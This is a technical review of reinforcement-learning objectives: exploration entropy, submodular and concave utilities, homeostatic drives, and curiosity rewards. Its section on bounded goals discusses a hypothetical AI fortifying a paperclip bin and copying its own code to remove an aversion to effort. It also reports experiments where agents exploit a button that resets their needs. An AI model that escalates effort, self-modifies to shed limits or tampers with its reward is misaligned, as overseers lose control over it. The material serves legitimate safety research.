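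Sometimes a designer wants variety between policies. DIAYN ("Diversity is all you need") trains a set of skills so that an observer can tell from the visited states which skill is running. Zahavy and colleagues show that this objective maximises a convex function instead of minimising one, so their convergence guarantee does not cover it. A skill can also score well while repeating one behaviour throughout, as long as no other skill does the same.

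### Policies that keep track of the run

Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, illustrate the problem with an agent that starts between two rooms and has just enough time to visit every spot in both. A person would explore one room, return to the middle and then explore the other. A memoryless agent cannot tell on its return whether it has already been left or right, so the best it can do is toss a coin each time. It enters the same room twice on half of its runs, but its coverage averaged over many runs is perfectly even.

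Their theorem shows that, in general, some deterministic policy with memory is always optimal for the expected entropy of a single run. A memoryless policy does worse whenever its best option is to randomise, because the randomness only compensates for not knowing what has already happened. As with the two songs, a clock can replace memory if the agent's actions always have the intended effect, but otherwise the agent can't work out from the time where it has been.

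Mutti and colleagues tested the theorem on two environments with three states each. In a simplified version of the two rooms, with nine steps, the policy with memory produced the best possible run every time, while the memoryless policy often did not. In the second environment, a river, the agent must work to reach the far end. Both policies reached it equally well, but only the one with memory could then even out its visits to the states it had passed on the way. Mutti and colleagues present these very small tests as illustrations of the theory.

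The companion paper on convex reinforcement learning includes an imitation task similar to the jazz listener's wish. The target was to spend a third of a twelve-step run in one state and two thirds in another. The policy optimised for single runs, which had memory, matched the target exactly, while the policy optimised for the average over infinitely many runs missed it on some runs.

Variety within a run also fits the reward hypothesis better than variety on average. A preference for variety within a run is a preference over histories, so a designer can include the whole history in the state, give zero reward until the last step and then give a reward of U(d). Mutti and colleagues prove that this ordinary reward is equivalent to the single-run objective. A score for expected occupancy can't, in general, be converted into an ordinary reward in this way. It can violate the independence axiom,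 as the constraint on the expected share of jazz did in the discussion of Bowling and colleagues.

Tracking the full history can require many states. An evening of twenty plays of two songs has about 2.1 million possible histories, counting unfinished ones. Finding the best policy with memory for single-run entropy is also NP-hard in general. Some objectives need much less than the full history. The square-root score depends only on how many times each song has played, so for that evening it is enough to track the number of plays so far and how many were of song A, which together take 231 values.

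*Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) develops this idea for endless discounted runs. The state includes the occupancy the agent has built up so far. Because of discounting, an early play counts for more than a late one, so occupancy takes far more values than a simple count. At each step, the agent uses Monte-Carlo tree search to simulate possible futures from its current position, takes the most promising action and searches again, rather than working out a policy for every possible value. With enough simulations, this finds the best action, and in the paper's experiments it outperformed the baselines on exploration, imitation and a task with several competing costs. The method requires a model of the environment.

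Mutti and colleagues suggest less demanding summaries for larger problems, such as a window of recent states or a count of visits that fades with time. The fading count has the same form as the stock that Liu and colleagues use for satiation, but here it records where the agent has been and does not change the reward.

### Rewards with diminishing returns

Submodular reinforcement learning also scores complete runs, but it scores the set of things an agent has visited instead of its shares of time. In symbols, the diminishing-returns condition that makes a score F submodular is

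F(X ∪ {v}) − F(X) ≥ F(Y ∪ {v}) − F(Y)

whenever Y contains everything in X and v is in neither. Suppose a drone flies along a row of numbered cells, and each photograph covers the cell below it and one on either side. The first photograph, from cell 5, covers three new cells. A second from cell 6 adds only cell 7. If the drone had already taken photographs from cells 5 and 8, the one from cell 6 would add nothing.

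An additive reward would give 3 for each of these photographs, so hovering over one cell would receive the same total reward as flying along the row. Entropy also handles this case imperfectly, because it treats neighbouring cells as no more alike than distant ones. A coverage function accounts for the overlap.

The square-root score is also submodular when applied to one evening, where it is 10√a + 8√b and a and b count the plays of each song. According to *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control*, an increasing concave function of an increasing submodular function is submodular, and so is a weighted sum of such functions. The first play of A adds 10, the second 4.1 and the third 3.2. The first play of B adds 8 and the second 3.3. A player that always picks the song with the largest gain therefore starts A, B, A, B.

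Greedy choice is less reliable when the agent has to travel. If it can pick items freely up to a fixed number, taking the largest gain each time guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. But a drone that heads for the nearest gain may run out of time before it reaches a richer area. Prajapat and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm for submodular reinforcement learning can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best value, even when the outcome of every action is known in advance. This is a worst-case result, so typical problems may still be manageable.

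Their algorithm, SubPO, adapts a standard policy-gradient method. It runs the current policy, records how much each new state adds to F, and makes an action more likely if large gains followed it. The gains over a run add up to F for the whole run, apart from the fixed contribution of the starting state. These gains are the same kind of history-dependent reward that Bowling and colleagues construct from a utility over histories.

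Prajapat and colleagues prove guarantees for SubPO in two special cases. In the first, each action leads to its own state from almost anywhere, so the agent's current position hardly limits where it can go next, and a variant of the algorithm achieves 63% of the best value. The second guarantee depends on the curvature c, which is the largest fraction of its original value that an item can lose because of what the agent already has. SubPO achieves at least 1 − c of the best value, so if no item ever loses more than half its value, the agent gets at least half of the best value. In the drone example, a photograph can lose all its value, so c is 1 and the bound guarantees only that the value is at least zero. For coverage, the standard use of submodular rewards, the evidence for SubPO is mostly experimental.

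Prajapat and colleagues ran six comparisons between SubPO and an otherwise identical method that added up a fixed value for each state. On a map of gorilla nests, the additive agent settled over one dense area, while the SubPO agent also covered others. In a racing simulation, a car earned reward for the track its camera could see. The additive agent stayed near the start, while the SubPO agent learned to drive the course. A four-legged robot stood still under additive reward and explored under SubPO. These results show the effect of an ill-suited reward, but the additive agents were weak baselines, and Prajapat and colleagues acknowledge that standard methods can train the car with other rewards.

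The experiments also compared SubPO with and without memory. On the gorilla map, the memoryless version did equally well and learned from fewer samples. Memory helped when the agent had to collect set numbers of several kinds of fruit, because it had to track what it had already collected. Memory helped most in a building with two rooms joined by a corridor. The memoryless agent mainly explored one side, although its state included the time and some memoryless policy could have covered both. The agent with memory learned to visit the other room, so memory can make a good policy easier to find even when the policy doesn't need it.

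In *Scalable Submodular Policy Optimization via Pruned Submodularity Graph*, Anand, Banerjee and Ali (2025) extend SubPO by discarding redundant states from each run before updating the policy. A state is redundant if it adds little once the agent has kept some other state. With their settings, each pass removes about 65% of the remaining states. They report higher rewards than the baselines.

### Concave utilities in large environments

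Most early algorithms for scoring occupancy kept a separate estimate for every state and action, which is impossible when states are images or robot positions. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 address this.

Milosevic and Scherf (2025) observe in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* that a nonlinear score changes almost linearly when the policy changes slightly. An algorithm can therefore treat the current slope as a reward, take a small step and recompute the slope. Popular actor-critic methods such as PPO already move in small steps, so they carry over to any differentiable score. Q-learning does not carry over directly, because it looks for the best policy under its current reward. When A's share is 0.60, the reward is 6.45 for A and 6.32 for B, so Q-learning would head for playing only A, although the share only needs to move to 0.61.

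The slope depends on the agent's own occupancy, which the agent has to estimate. Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Scalable General Utility Reinforcement Learning*, fit a probability model, such as a neural network, to the states that the agent visits, so the error in the estimate depends on the number of parameters in the model and not on the number of states. Under further assumptions, they prove that their algorithm approaches the best policy for concave scores. For other scores, it may stop at a policy that no small change improves. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly divides its results for a worst-case version of the problem. It proves global convergence for small environments with a known model, where the algorithm can work on occupancies directly, but only a local guarantee for policies in general.

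The agent must also explore to discover which states it can reach before it can balance its time among them. Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, gave an efficient algorithm for environments whose dynamics depend on a limited number of known features. Apart from an error that depends on the chosen class of policies, halving the error takes about four times as many runs. Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same rate in comparable environments, so by this measure a concave score is no harder to learn than a sum of rewards.

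The guarantee covers a mixture that picks one of the trained policies at random, and the score again depends on averages over many runs. Lin and colleagues also score each time step separately and add up the results. In their maximum-entropy example, a player that flips a coin once to choose song A or B and then repeats that song all evening gets the highest score, because the two songs are equally likely at every step. A player that always alternates, starting with A, gets the lowest score, because an observer could predict every song.

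## Satiation as the regulation of internal needs

Food is worth less to someone who has just eaten. A score for the whole evening suits a listener who wants a balance of songs, but it does not explain this drop in value. Homeostatic reinforcement learning models it by giving the agent internal needs, such as hunger and thirst, and rewarding the agent for bringing them closer to their target levels. The method is named after homeostasis, the process by which a living body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and other variables within narrow bounds.

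Formally, this is another enlarged state, because the reward is Markov once the state includes the current needs. But the designer chooses the target levels and a measure of distance from them, rather than a reward for each food at each level of satiation. Those rewards follow from the two choices.

### Needs, set points and drive

In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that animals learn whatever reduces their drives, such as the drive to eat. His theory dominated research on motivation for about two decades, but some observations did not fit it. Animals shiver at a signal that cold is coming, before they are cold. Money motivates people although it relieves no bodily need by itself. Food injected into a vein relieves hunger but is not rewarding.

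Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned Hull's idea into a reward that a learning algorithm can use. It has three parts:

- **Set point.** Each internal variable hᵢ has an ideal level hᵢ\*.
- **Drive.** A single number, D(h) = (Σ |hᵢ\* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m), measures how far the variables are from their set points. The designer chooses n and m.
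- **Reward.** An action earns the fall in drive that it causes, D(before) − D(after). If the drive rises, the reward is negative.

With one need, n = 2 and m = 1, the drive is the square of the deficit. An agent that is 4 units short of food then earns the following rewards:

| Units eaten | Distance from set point | Drive | Reward for the last unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 short | 16 | |
| 1 | 3 short | 9 | 7 |
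| 2 | 2 short | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 short | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 over | 1 | −1 |

The squared drive also makes the agent risk-averse. Two units for certain give a reward of 12, while a coin toss between four units and none gives an average reward of 8.

If the drive is the straight-line distance from the set points (n = m = 2), one unmet need can reduce the reward for meeting another. A meal that removes a food deficit of 3 earns a reward of 3 if the agent is not thirsty. If the agent is also 4 units short of water, the same meal lowers the drive only from 5 to 4 and earns a reward of 1. Keramati and Gutkin connect this to evidence that deprivation of one kind suppresses other appetites, as hunger suppresses sexual behaviour.

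Learning accounts for the first two observations that troubled Hull. An agent that maximises long-term reward can value money because it buys food, and can shiver now to avoid a larger deviation later. To explain the third, Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates the effect of food from its taste, before digestion. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in the mouth but not for water delivered straight to the stomach. However, when the animals stopped depended on the total amount of water they received by either route.

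Keramati and Gutkin model overeating as the result of a wrong estimate. Suppose a tasty food gives a bonus reward of 2 per unit however full the agent is. Starting from a deficit of 4, the rewards for successive units become 9, 7, 5, 3, 1 and −1, so the agent eats one unit too many. With a squared drive, a bonus T on a portion of size k shifts the effective set point by T/(2k). The bonus also removes any limit on total reward, because the agent can collect it again whenever its hunger returns.

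### Why the agent must discount

Without the bonus and without discounting, the rewards sum to the starting drive minus the final drive, because the drive at the end of one step is the drive at the start of the next and the intermediate terms cancel. An agent therefore collects 16 whether it eats four units at once, waits a week before eating them, or overeats to a dangerous degree and then fasts back to its set point.

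Discounting breaks the tie. For a path that ends at the set point, Keramati and Gutkin show that

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …),

where D₀ is the starting drive. The agent cannot change D₀, so it can raise its return only by lowering the discounted sum of later drives. Seeking reward and staying close to the set point are then the same objective. With γ = 0.9, eating at once returns about 14.7, and waiting four steps first returns about 9.6.

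Keramati and Gutkin take this as a reason for animals to discount. It also restricts designers, because under a long-run average every policy that keeps the needs within bounds scores exactly zero. The two-song player could average 9 per play because a song became fresh again without any penalty. Here, the return of a need brings a negative reward as large as the positive reward for relieving it. A designer who prefers averages can instead penalize the agent at each step for its current drive.

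*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) mentions a connection to reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards that speed up learning without changing which policy is best. If D is the drive, the homeostatic reward splits into a shaping term, D(before) − γD(after), and a penalty of (1 − γ)D(after). Only the penalty affects which behaviour is best, and with γ = 0.99 it is one hundredth of the drive per step. Most of the reward at each step is therefore shaping that cancels out over time.

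Satiation also requires recovery, the return of a need after it has been met. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, point out that internal levels in the original theory stay fixed when the agent is inactive, so an agent could reach its set point once and never act again. Their agents instead use up resources continuously. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024) gives the matching result for continuous time, that the return equals the current drive plus ln γ times the discounted total of future drive. Since ln γ is negative, a higher return still means less deviation.

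### What simulated agents do

Agents trained on this reward can learn to act before a need arises. Keramati and Gutkin modelled an experiment in which rats received alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. When the cue came without alcohol on the ninth day, the rats' temperature rose above normal, which suggests that they had learned to warm up in advance. The simulated agent learned the same response because warming up in advance reduced the total deviation.

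In their review, Yoshida and colleagues describe other behaviour that nobody rewarded directly. Simulated animals learn to move their whole bodies because they have to reach food. An agent may also accept a larger deviation in one variable to correct another, as a body does when it runs a fever to fight an infection. The review highlights work by Dulberg and colleagues, who gave each need its own learner and had the learners compete to choose the next action. This seemed to work better than a single learner in complex environments. Other researchers have trained agents on camera images and run the method on real robots.

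It is less clear whether the agents can learn safely. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, an agent that started with no knowledge, 30 units from its set point, never strayed more than 40 units away in a million steps. Each action changed its level by only one unit, so it could learn from a small mistake before making a larger one. Learning this way does not protect an agent from a single action with a large effect, or from a long search for food. Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues simulated an agent that had to find two resources in an unfamiliar area while coping with fatigue. It eventually kept its levels of both close to their set points, but they fell below zero before it had learned where to go.

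Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their theory covers only rewards that depend on a regulated variable, and they leave novelty and social rewards to future work. A music player could treat the time since a song last played as a need, but the set point for that need can't be found by measuring the listener's body.

### The case for bounded goals

Some researchers see homeostasis as both a model of appetite and a way to make AI safer. An agent rewarded for every paperclip always has a reason to make another, whereas an agent with a target of 100 and a penalty for extra clips has a reason to stop. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2025) argues that bounded objectives lower the stakes of optimisation and so weaken the incentive for extreme actions.

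Pihlakas also proposes diminishing returns for goals with no natural limit, such as earning money, so that a large gain on one goal cannot easily make up for neglect of another. Squared drives have a similar effect on needs. An agent that is 4 units short of both food and water has a drive of 32. If it can obtain only 4 units, using them all for food lowers the drive to 16, while splitting them equally lowers it to 8. Both choices would score the same on a linear measure.

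Writing down such a goal does not ensure that an agent learns it. Pihlakas tested three standard algorithms in small grid worlds after about a million training steps each. The table gives average scores for the best of three network designs, with a new layout in each episode:

| Task | Random actions | DQN | PPO | A2C | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat as much as possible | 0.85 | 19.88 | 9.46 | 0.62 | 19.90 |
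| Keep food within a range | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.28 | −92.29 | 8.20 |
| Keep food and drink within a range | −181.76 | −182.10 | −184.48 | −184.54 | 16.12 |

DQN was almost perfect at eating without limit but no better than chance at eating the right amount. The agents could observe their internal levels, so they did not fail for lack of a record of the past. The hand-written rules show that the tasks were possible. Even when the layout never changed, the best learned score for regulating food was −72.91. The scores do not show why the algorithms failed. Language models have trouble with similar tasks, as a later section describes.

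Hormetic alignment (Henry, 2025) sets limits on behaviours rather than on needs. Hormesis is a pattern in which a small dose helps and a large one harms. In one analysis, drinking up to 600 ml of coffee a day was associated with a lower risk of depression, and drinking more was associated with a higher risk. The proposal draws on opponent-process theory, in which a pleasant reaction is followed by a weaker but longer unpleasant one. If someone repeats the behaviour too soon, the unpleasant reactions add up.

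A designer would use this model to estimate, for each behaviour, the amount that does the most good and the amount beyond which the behaviour does net harm. With a squared drive and a starting deficit of 4, for example, total reward rises to 16 after four units and returns to zero after eight, so four is the best amount and eight is the limit. Spacing the units out raises both numbers, because the need has time to return.

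Henry's algorithm keeps a database of such estimates. When the agent considers an action, it looks up similar behaviours, or asks a person if it finds none, and then works out the best amount and the limit before choosing. Much depends on what counts as similar, because an agent that has reached its limit for making paperclips might treat making staples, or ordering paperclips from a factory, as a new behaviour with its own limit. Henry also concedes that tolerance, addiction and other cumulative effects make the limits hard to estimate.

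### Unlimited effort for a limited goal

Critics of bounded goals argue that a limit on the goal does not limit the effort. Suppose an AI's goal is to have exactly 100 paperclips in a bin, and the bin already holds 100. If the chance that they stay there is 99.99%, the AI can still gain by raising it to 99.9999%, perhaps by building a fortress around the bin. If a designer made effort itself unpleasant for the AI, the AI could copy its own code, remove the aversion to effort from the copy, and have the copy build the fortress.

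Defenders reply that this AI has only one goal. If an agent had many goals, the fortress would interfere with some of them, and each extra wall would add less than the last. They also deny that making a copy has no downside, since the original agent remains responsible for what the copy does. And whoever asked for 100 paperclips probably wants to take them away and use them, so the agent has no reason to guard the bin forever.

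These replies depend on which goals the designer included. Responsibility for the copy restrains the agent only if its reward counts the harm the copy does, and the fortress conflicts with another goal only if the designer included that goal.

Squared penalties also limit only what an agent can gain, so an agent at its set point has nothing to gain but can lose any amount. A 1% risk of a deviation of 100 carries an expected penalty of 100, more than six times what the hungry agent gained by removing its whole deficit. Anyone able to threaten such a deviation could push the agent into drastic action. Supporters of homeostatic goals acknowledge this problem. They also acknowledge that badly chosen set points are dangerous and that agents without limits may gain more power than agents with them.

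### A reward with a cap of 0.75

The safety argument is about what a reward gives an agent reason to do, and *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether a standard learner behaves that way. In the main task, DoorKey, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world within 640 steps. In a second task, KeyCorridor, it must use a key to reach a ball. The reward for success is between 0.1 and 1, with faster solutions rewarded more, and the reward for failure is zero.

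Metoyer added three needs that the agent can observe, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Seeing a view for the first time in an episode lowers the need to explore by 0.1. Picking up an object can remove the whole need to grasp, and opening a door can remove the whole need to open. All three needs grow by a fixed amount at every step. The drive is the sum of their squares, and the agent receives any decrease in the drive as reward, in addition to the task reward.

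Each need starts at 0.5, so the starting drive is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Because of the cancellation described above, no policy can get more than 0.75 from its needs in an episode, with or without discounting. An episode that fails the task therefore returns at most 0.75. Solving DoorKey in 17 steps, the median length of the shortest route, gives a reward of about 0.98 from the task alone.

Needs that grow on the way to the goal can reduce that advantage, so Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task. In every layout, and at every growth rate used in training, at least one solution returned more than 0.75. At the fastest rate in DoorKey, the shortest route did not always beat the cap, and in those layouts the agent had to drop the key and pick it up again once.

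### A button that resets the needs

In some runs, Metoyer gave the agent a button that set all three needs to zero. Pressing it at the start gives an immediate reward of 0.75. Later presses only recover the reward the agent has lost as its needs grew back. The button resembles the "noisy television" that can distract a curious agent, but the total reward it can give is capped.

Metoyer trained agents with the PPO algorithm, an optional part of which rescales its estimates of how good each action was within every batch of data. These are the numbers of DoorKey runs that learned to solve the task:

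| Growth of needs per step | Rescaling | Without the button | With the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 1/160 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/40 | On | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 1/40 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In total, 71 of 80 runs succeeded without the button and 2 of 80 with it. In KeyCorridor, all 20 runs succeeded without the button and none with it.

The agents pressed the button on 6% to 10% of steps when needs grew slowly and on 19% to 27% when needs grew quickly. Random choice among the seven actions would press it on 14% of steps, so the agents were not pressing it obsessively. Otherwise their behaviour stayed close to random. In DoorKey they picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six. Their needs stayed low, and they collected 93% to 96% of the maximum reward available from needs, but their total return was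 less than half that of the best solutions on the same layouts.

The optimal policy for this reward would have solved the task, so the failure was in learning. Metoyer suggests that nearly random pressing already collects almost all the available relief, though the experiments do not test this. Frequent small changes in the needs may then obscure the rare reward for reaching the goal. The records fit this explanation. Of the 80 DoorKey runs with the button, 79 reached the goal at least once, but of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only seven had begun to learn how to reach it.

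The result therefore does not refute the argument about incentives, but it shows that removing an incentive does not guarantee the behaviour. The optimum also includes some tampering, which would matter to a designer who wanted none. In the settings with a button, the best solutions Metoyer found pressed it once or twice and then finished the task.

Metoyer tested one algorithm and barely varied its settings, and other settings might avoid the collapse. The amount of random exploration seems especially important, because the failed policies were so close to random. The check of the optimum also assumes that the agent sees the whole layout, but the trained agents saw only a 7 × 7 area. Because of a bug in the code, the agents also received no reward for opening doors during the first episode in each training environment, and the effect on the results is unknown.

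In DoorKey, with rescaling on and slow growth, the needs helped as long as the agent could not reset them. Agents solved the task in 11 of 20 runs with only the task reward, in all 20 with the needs added, and in one when they also had the button that reset the needs.

Penalizing each button press restored performance on the task. With a penalty of 0.01, three of 20 runs succeeded, and with 0.1 all 20 did, although they learned more slowly than agents without a button. Metoyer had predicted about three successes at 0.1. In a simplified version of the task, the best policy stops pressing once the penalty exceeds about 0.011, well below the 0.1 at which every run succeeded. A designer can penalize tampering this way only after finding the button and a way to detect its use.

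### Repeated pick-ups and refilling needs

An agent whose needs refill can also learn to repeat a useful action for its own sake. In DoorKey without the button, some agents kept dropping the key and picking it up again. With rescaling on, this happened in 0 of 20 runs at a growth rate of 1/160, 4 at 1/60, 9 at 1/40 and 18 at 1/30. The repetition relieved the agent's need to grasp but did not benefit it overall, because the other two needs rose almost to their maximum. At the fastest growth rate, such agents lost more than 1 point of reward per episode from their needs.

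With rescaling off, none of the runs with refilling needs settled into this habit, but all 20 runs with a fixed bonus for every event did, with about 297 pick-ups per episode. The fixed bonus had no cap, so this comparison somewhat supports the idea that bounded rewards discourage repetition. However, agents with only the task reward never learned DoorKey with rescaling off, so turning it off is not a general remedy. In KeyCorridor, agents often repeated pick-ups early in training, but nearly all stopped.

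Needs that refilled did not speed up learning, although Metoyer had also expected them to do so by creating urgency. Agents whose needs grew at 1/160 first solved DoorKey after a median of about 312,000 steps, compared with 283,000 for agents whose needs never refilled. The benefit seems to come from the first reward for the key and the door, which the designer chose because they were steps towards the goal.

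To remove that help, Metoyer trained agents with only the need to explore and compared them with agents that received a novelty bonus. The bonus was proportional to 1/√N for the Nth sighting of the same view within an episode. Agents with the bonus succeeded in 17 of 20 runs, compared with 11 for an exploration need that grew slowly and none for one that grew faster, possibly because a growing need reduces the agent's reward even when nothing new is within reach, whereas the novelty bonus never falls below zero.

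## Boredom and curiosity as signals for learning

The novelty bonus in Metoyer's last comparison is an intrinsic reward, which an agent generates from its own experience. Designers usually multiply it by a weight and add it to the task reward. Some intrinsic rewards depend on how unfamiliar an observation is, and others on how much the agent is learning from it. With the second kind, boredom marks an activity from which the agent has nothing left to learn, regardless of how recently or often the agent has done it.

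### From prediction error to learning progress

Schmidhuber (1991), in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, proposed rewarding an agent whenever its model of the world made a wrong prediction. The agent seeks out situations it predicts badly. As its model of them improves, the reward falls and the agent loses interest, which Schmidhuber called boredom. It then moves on to something it still cannot predict.

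The scheme breaks down if part of the world is random, because predictions of that part never improve and the reward never falls. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, described this flaw and proposed rewarding improvement in the predictions instead of the errors themselves. Suppose an agent can listen to a tune or to static, and each visit to the tune halves its prediction error:

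| Visit | Error on the tune | Progress on the tune | Error on the static | Progress on the static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for error plays the tune once and then listens to static forever, because the error on the tune has fallen to 4 while the error on the static stays at 5. An agent rewarded for progress ignores the static and stays with the tune until it has little left to learn. Its total reward from the tune cannot exceed 8, the starting error, just as the total reward for meeting a need could not exceed the starting drive.

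Schmidhuber tested the idea in a simulated world with 100 states, where some reactions were random and others followed fixed rules. The model's error on the rule-governed reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration, because the agent soon concentrated on the states where its model could improve.

Robots that do many different things need a more careful measure. Suppose a robot predicts the results of gripping an object with an error of 9 and then switches to tracking a moving light, which it already predicts with an error of 2. Its error has fallen by 7, although it has learned nothing. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, showed that such false progress can make a robot switch constantly between activities. Their system divides the robot's experience into regions of similar situations and compares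 errors only within a region. Progress is

L = (average error 15 predictions ago) − (average error now),

where each average covers roughly the last 25 predictions in that region. The averaging matters because comparing errors just before and after a single experience, as Schmidhuber did, is sensitive to chance.

Oudeyer and colleagues put a robot on a baby's play mat with objects it could learn to manipulate. The robot began with situations that were easy to learn, moved on to harder ones, and avoided those where it could learn nothing. Nobody had programmed this order. The researchers compare the system to a drive for food or warmth, but the robot's drive has no set point, since it tries to keep its learning progress as high as possible.

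### Rewards for unfamiliar observations

Learning progress is hard to measure, so many researchers reward unfamiliarity instead. The simplest method counts visits. Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, give two common versions. One is a bonus of 1 for the first visit to a state and nothing afterwards. The other is β/√N, where N is the number of visits and β sets the size of the bonus. With β = 1, it falls like this:

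| Visit | 1 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 25 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus | 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Unlike learning progress, the total has no limit. The first 100 visits earn about 18.6, and the sum keeps growing.

Exact counts don't help when observations are camera images, because two images are almost never identical. In 2016, Bellemare and colleagues proposed pseudo-counts, which are calculated from a model that assigns a probability to each observation. If one sighting raises an observation's probability from 1/4 to 2/5, the change matches a count going from one in four observations to two in five, so the pseudo-count before the sighting was 1. If the probability barely changes, the pseudo-count is high and the bonus is small.

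Random network distillation, which Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses two neural networks. One has random weights that never change, so it turns each observation into an arbitrary but fixed list of numbers. The agent trains the other network to reproduce those numbers for the observations it meets. The bonus is the squared difference between the two outputs:

bonus = ‖f(s′) − f̂(s′)‖²,

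where f is the fixed network, f̂ is the trained one and s′ is the new state. The difference is large for unfamiliar observations and shrinks as similar ones recur.

These bonuses usually compare an observation with everything the agent has met during training. Episodic bonuses compare it only with the current run and start afresh with the next. Never Give Up, which Badia and colleagues proposed in 2020, includes a bonus of this type. Another is E3B, which Malegaonkar and colleagues combined with different kinds of memory. Its formula is

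bonus = φᵀC⁻¹φ,

where φ is a list of numbers describing the current observation and C is a matrix that summarises the earlier observations in the run. The bonus is large if φ differs from what came before. When each state has its own entry in φ, the formula reduces to a count. With a standard setting, the first visit in a run earns 1, the second ½ and the third ⅓.

### The noisy television

Researchers call an agent's attraction to unlearnable randomness, such as static on a screen, the noisy-television problem. Hou, An and Du (2025) explain it in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* using two kinds of uncertainty: epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data and shrinks with experience, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world and which experience cannot remove. A useful intrinsic reward should respond only to epistemic uncertainty.

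One method, from 2017, predicts only the features of an observation that the agent's actions can affect. This should exclude a television the agent cannot control, but not one it can operate with a remote. Another, from 2019, trains several models and rewards disagreement between their predictions, since models trained on enough static should all converge on the same average prediction. A 2022 method estimates how noisy each situation is and subtracts that estimate from the prediction error.

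Hou and colleagues return to learning progress. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, trains one network to predict the next observation and another to predict how large the first network's error was before its latest update. The reward is

r = (expected log error before the update) − (log error now).

Halving the error earns a reward of about 0.69, whatever the error's initial size. Static earns no reward on average, because the expected and current errors are equally large.

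In one test, a picture of a handwritten 0 always led to the same picture, while a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The reward from Learning Progress Monitoring fell to zero for both after about 150 steps. The reward from the method that subtracts estimated noise took about 400 steps to do so and was temporarily higher for the random digits. A bonus based on distance from earlier states in the same run was higher for the random digits throughout.

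Another test used a simulated car in a valley. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and replaced its readings with random numbers. The table gives the share of possible positions and speeds that the agent visited:

| Intrinsic reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement between models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Error on features the agent can affect | 90.9% | 12.8% |
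| Distance from earlier states in the run | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |

Learning progress was the most robust method, but others explored more when there was no noise. In the noisy version, learning progress's lead over model disagreement was small compared with the variation between runs, and each method was run only five times.

The bonus also faded and returned as a theory of boredom would predict. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, where points are very rare, it declined as the agent exhausted the rooms it could reach. After about 20 million steps the agent entered a new region, and the bonus rose sharply. Random network distillation needed about 50 million steps to make similar progress. Never Give Up scored no points in 50 million steps. This is weak evidence against it, because Hou and colleagues had to rebuild it from its published description and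 did not train it for longer.

*Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) also measures learning progress, but inside the model, by comparing the change that a new example would make to the parameters with a running average of recent changes. A learnable pattern tends to push the parameters in a consistent direction, whereas the effects of noise tend to cancel out. The paper treats learning progress as an abstract target, and prediction error, its change over time and the new measure as proxies for it.

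### Optimal behaviour that learns less

Better estimates help only if the reward favours learning. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, test this with a machine whose alarm will ring once after an unknown delay or never. There is also a display that shows random digits and colours when the agent presses buttons. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between playing with the display and inspecting the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but switches the display off. The agent already knows the display's probabilities, so it can learn nothing from playing, and it can hear the alarm whichever option it chooses.

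Inspecting is more informative, because an agent that has inspected can simulate the display, while an agent that has not can't conclude from any finite silence that the alarm will never ring. Yet several intrinsic rewards favour the display. With a count bonus, every optimal policy skips inspection when the bonus is summed over 64 or more steps. A reward for surprising observations has the same result at any discount factor. So does empowerment, a reward for influence over future observations, because pressing buttons changes the display. In another small environment, the best policy under a maximum-entropy objective also misses the informative option.

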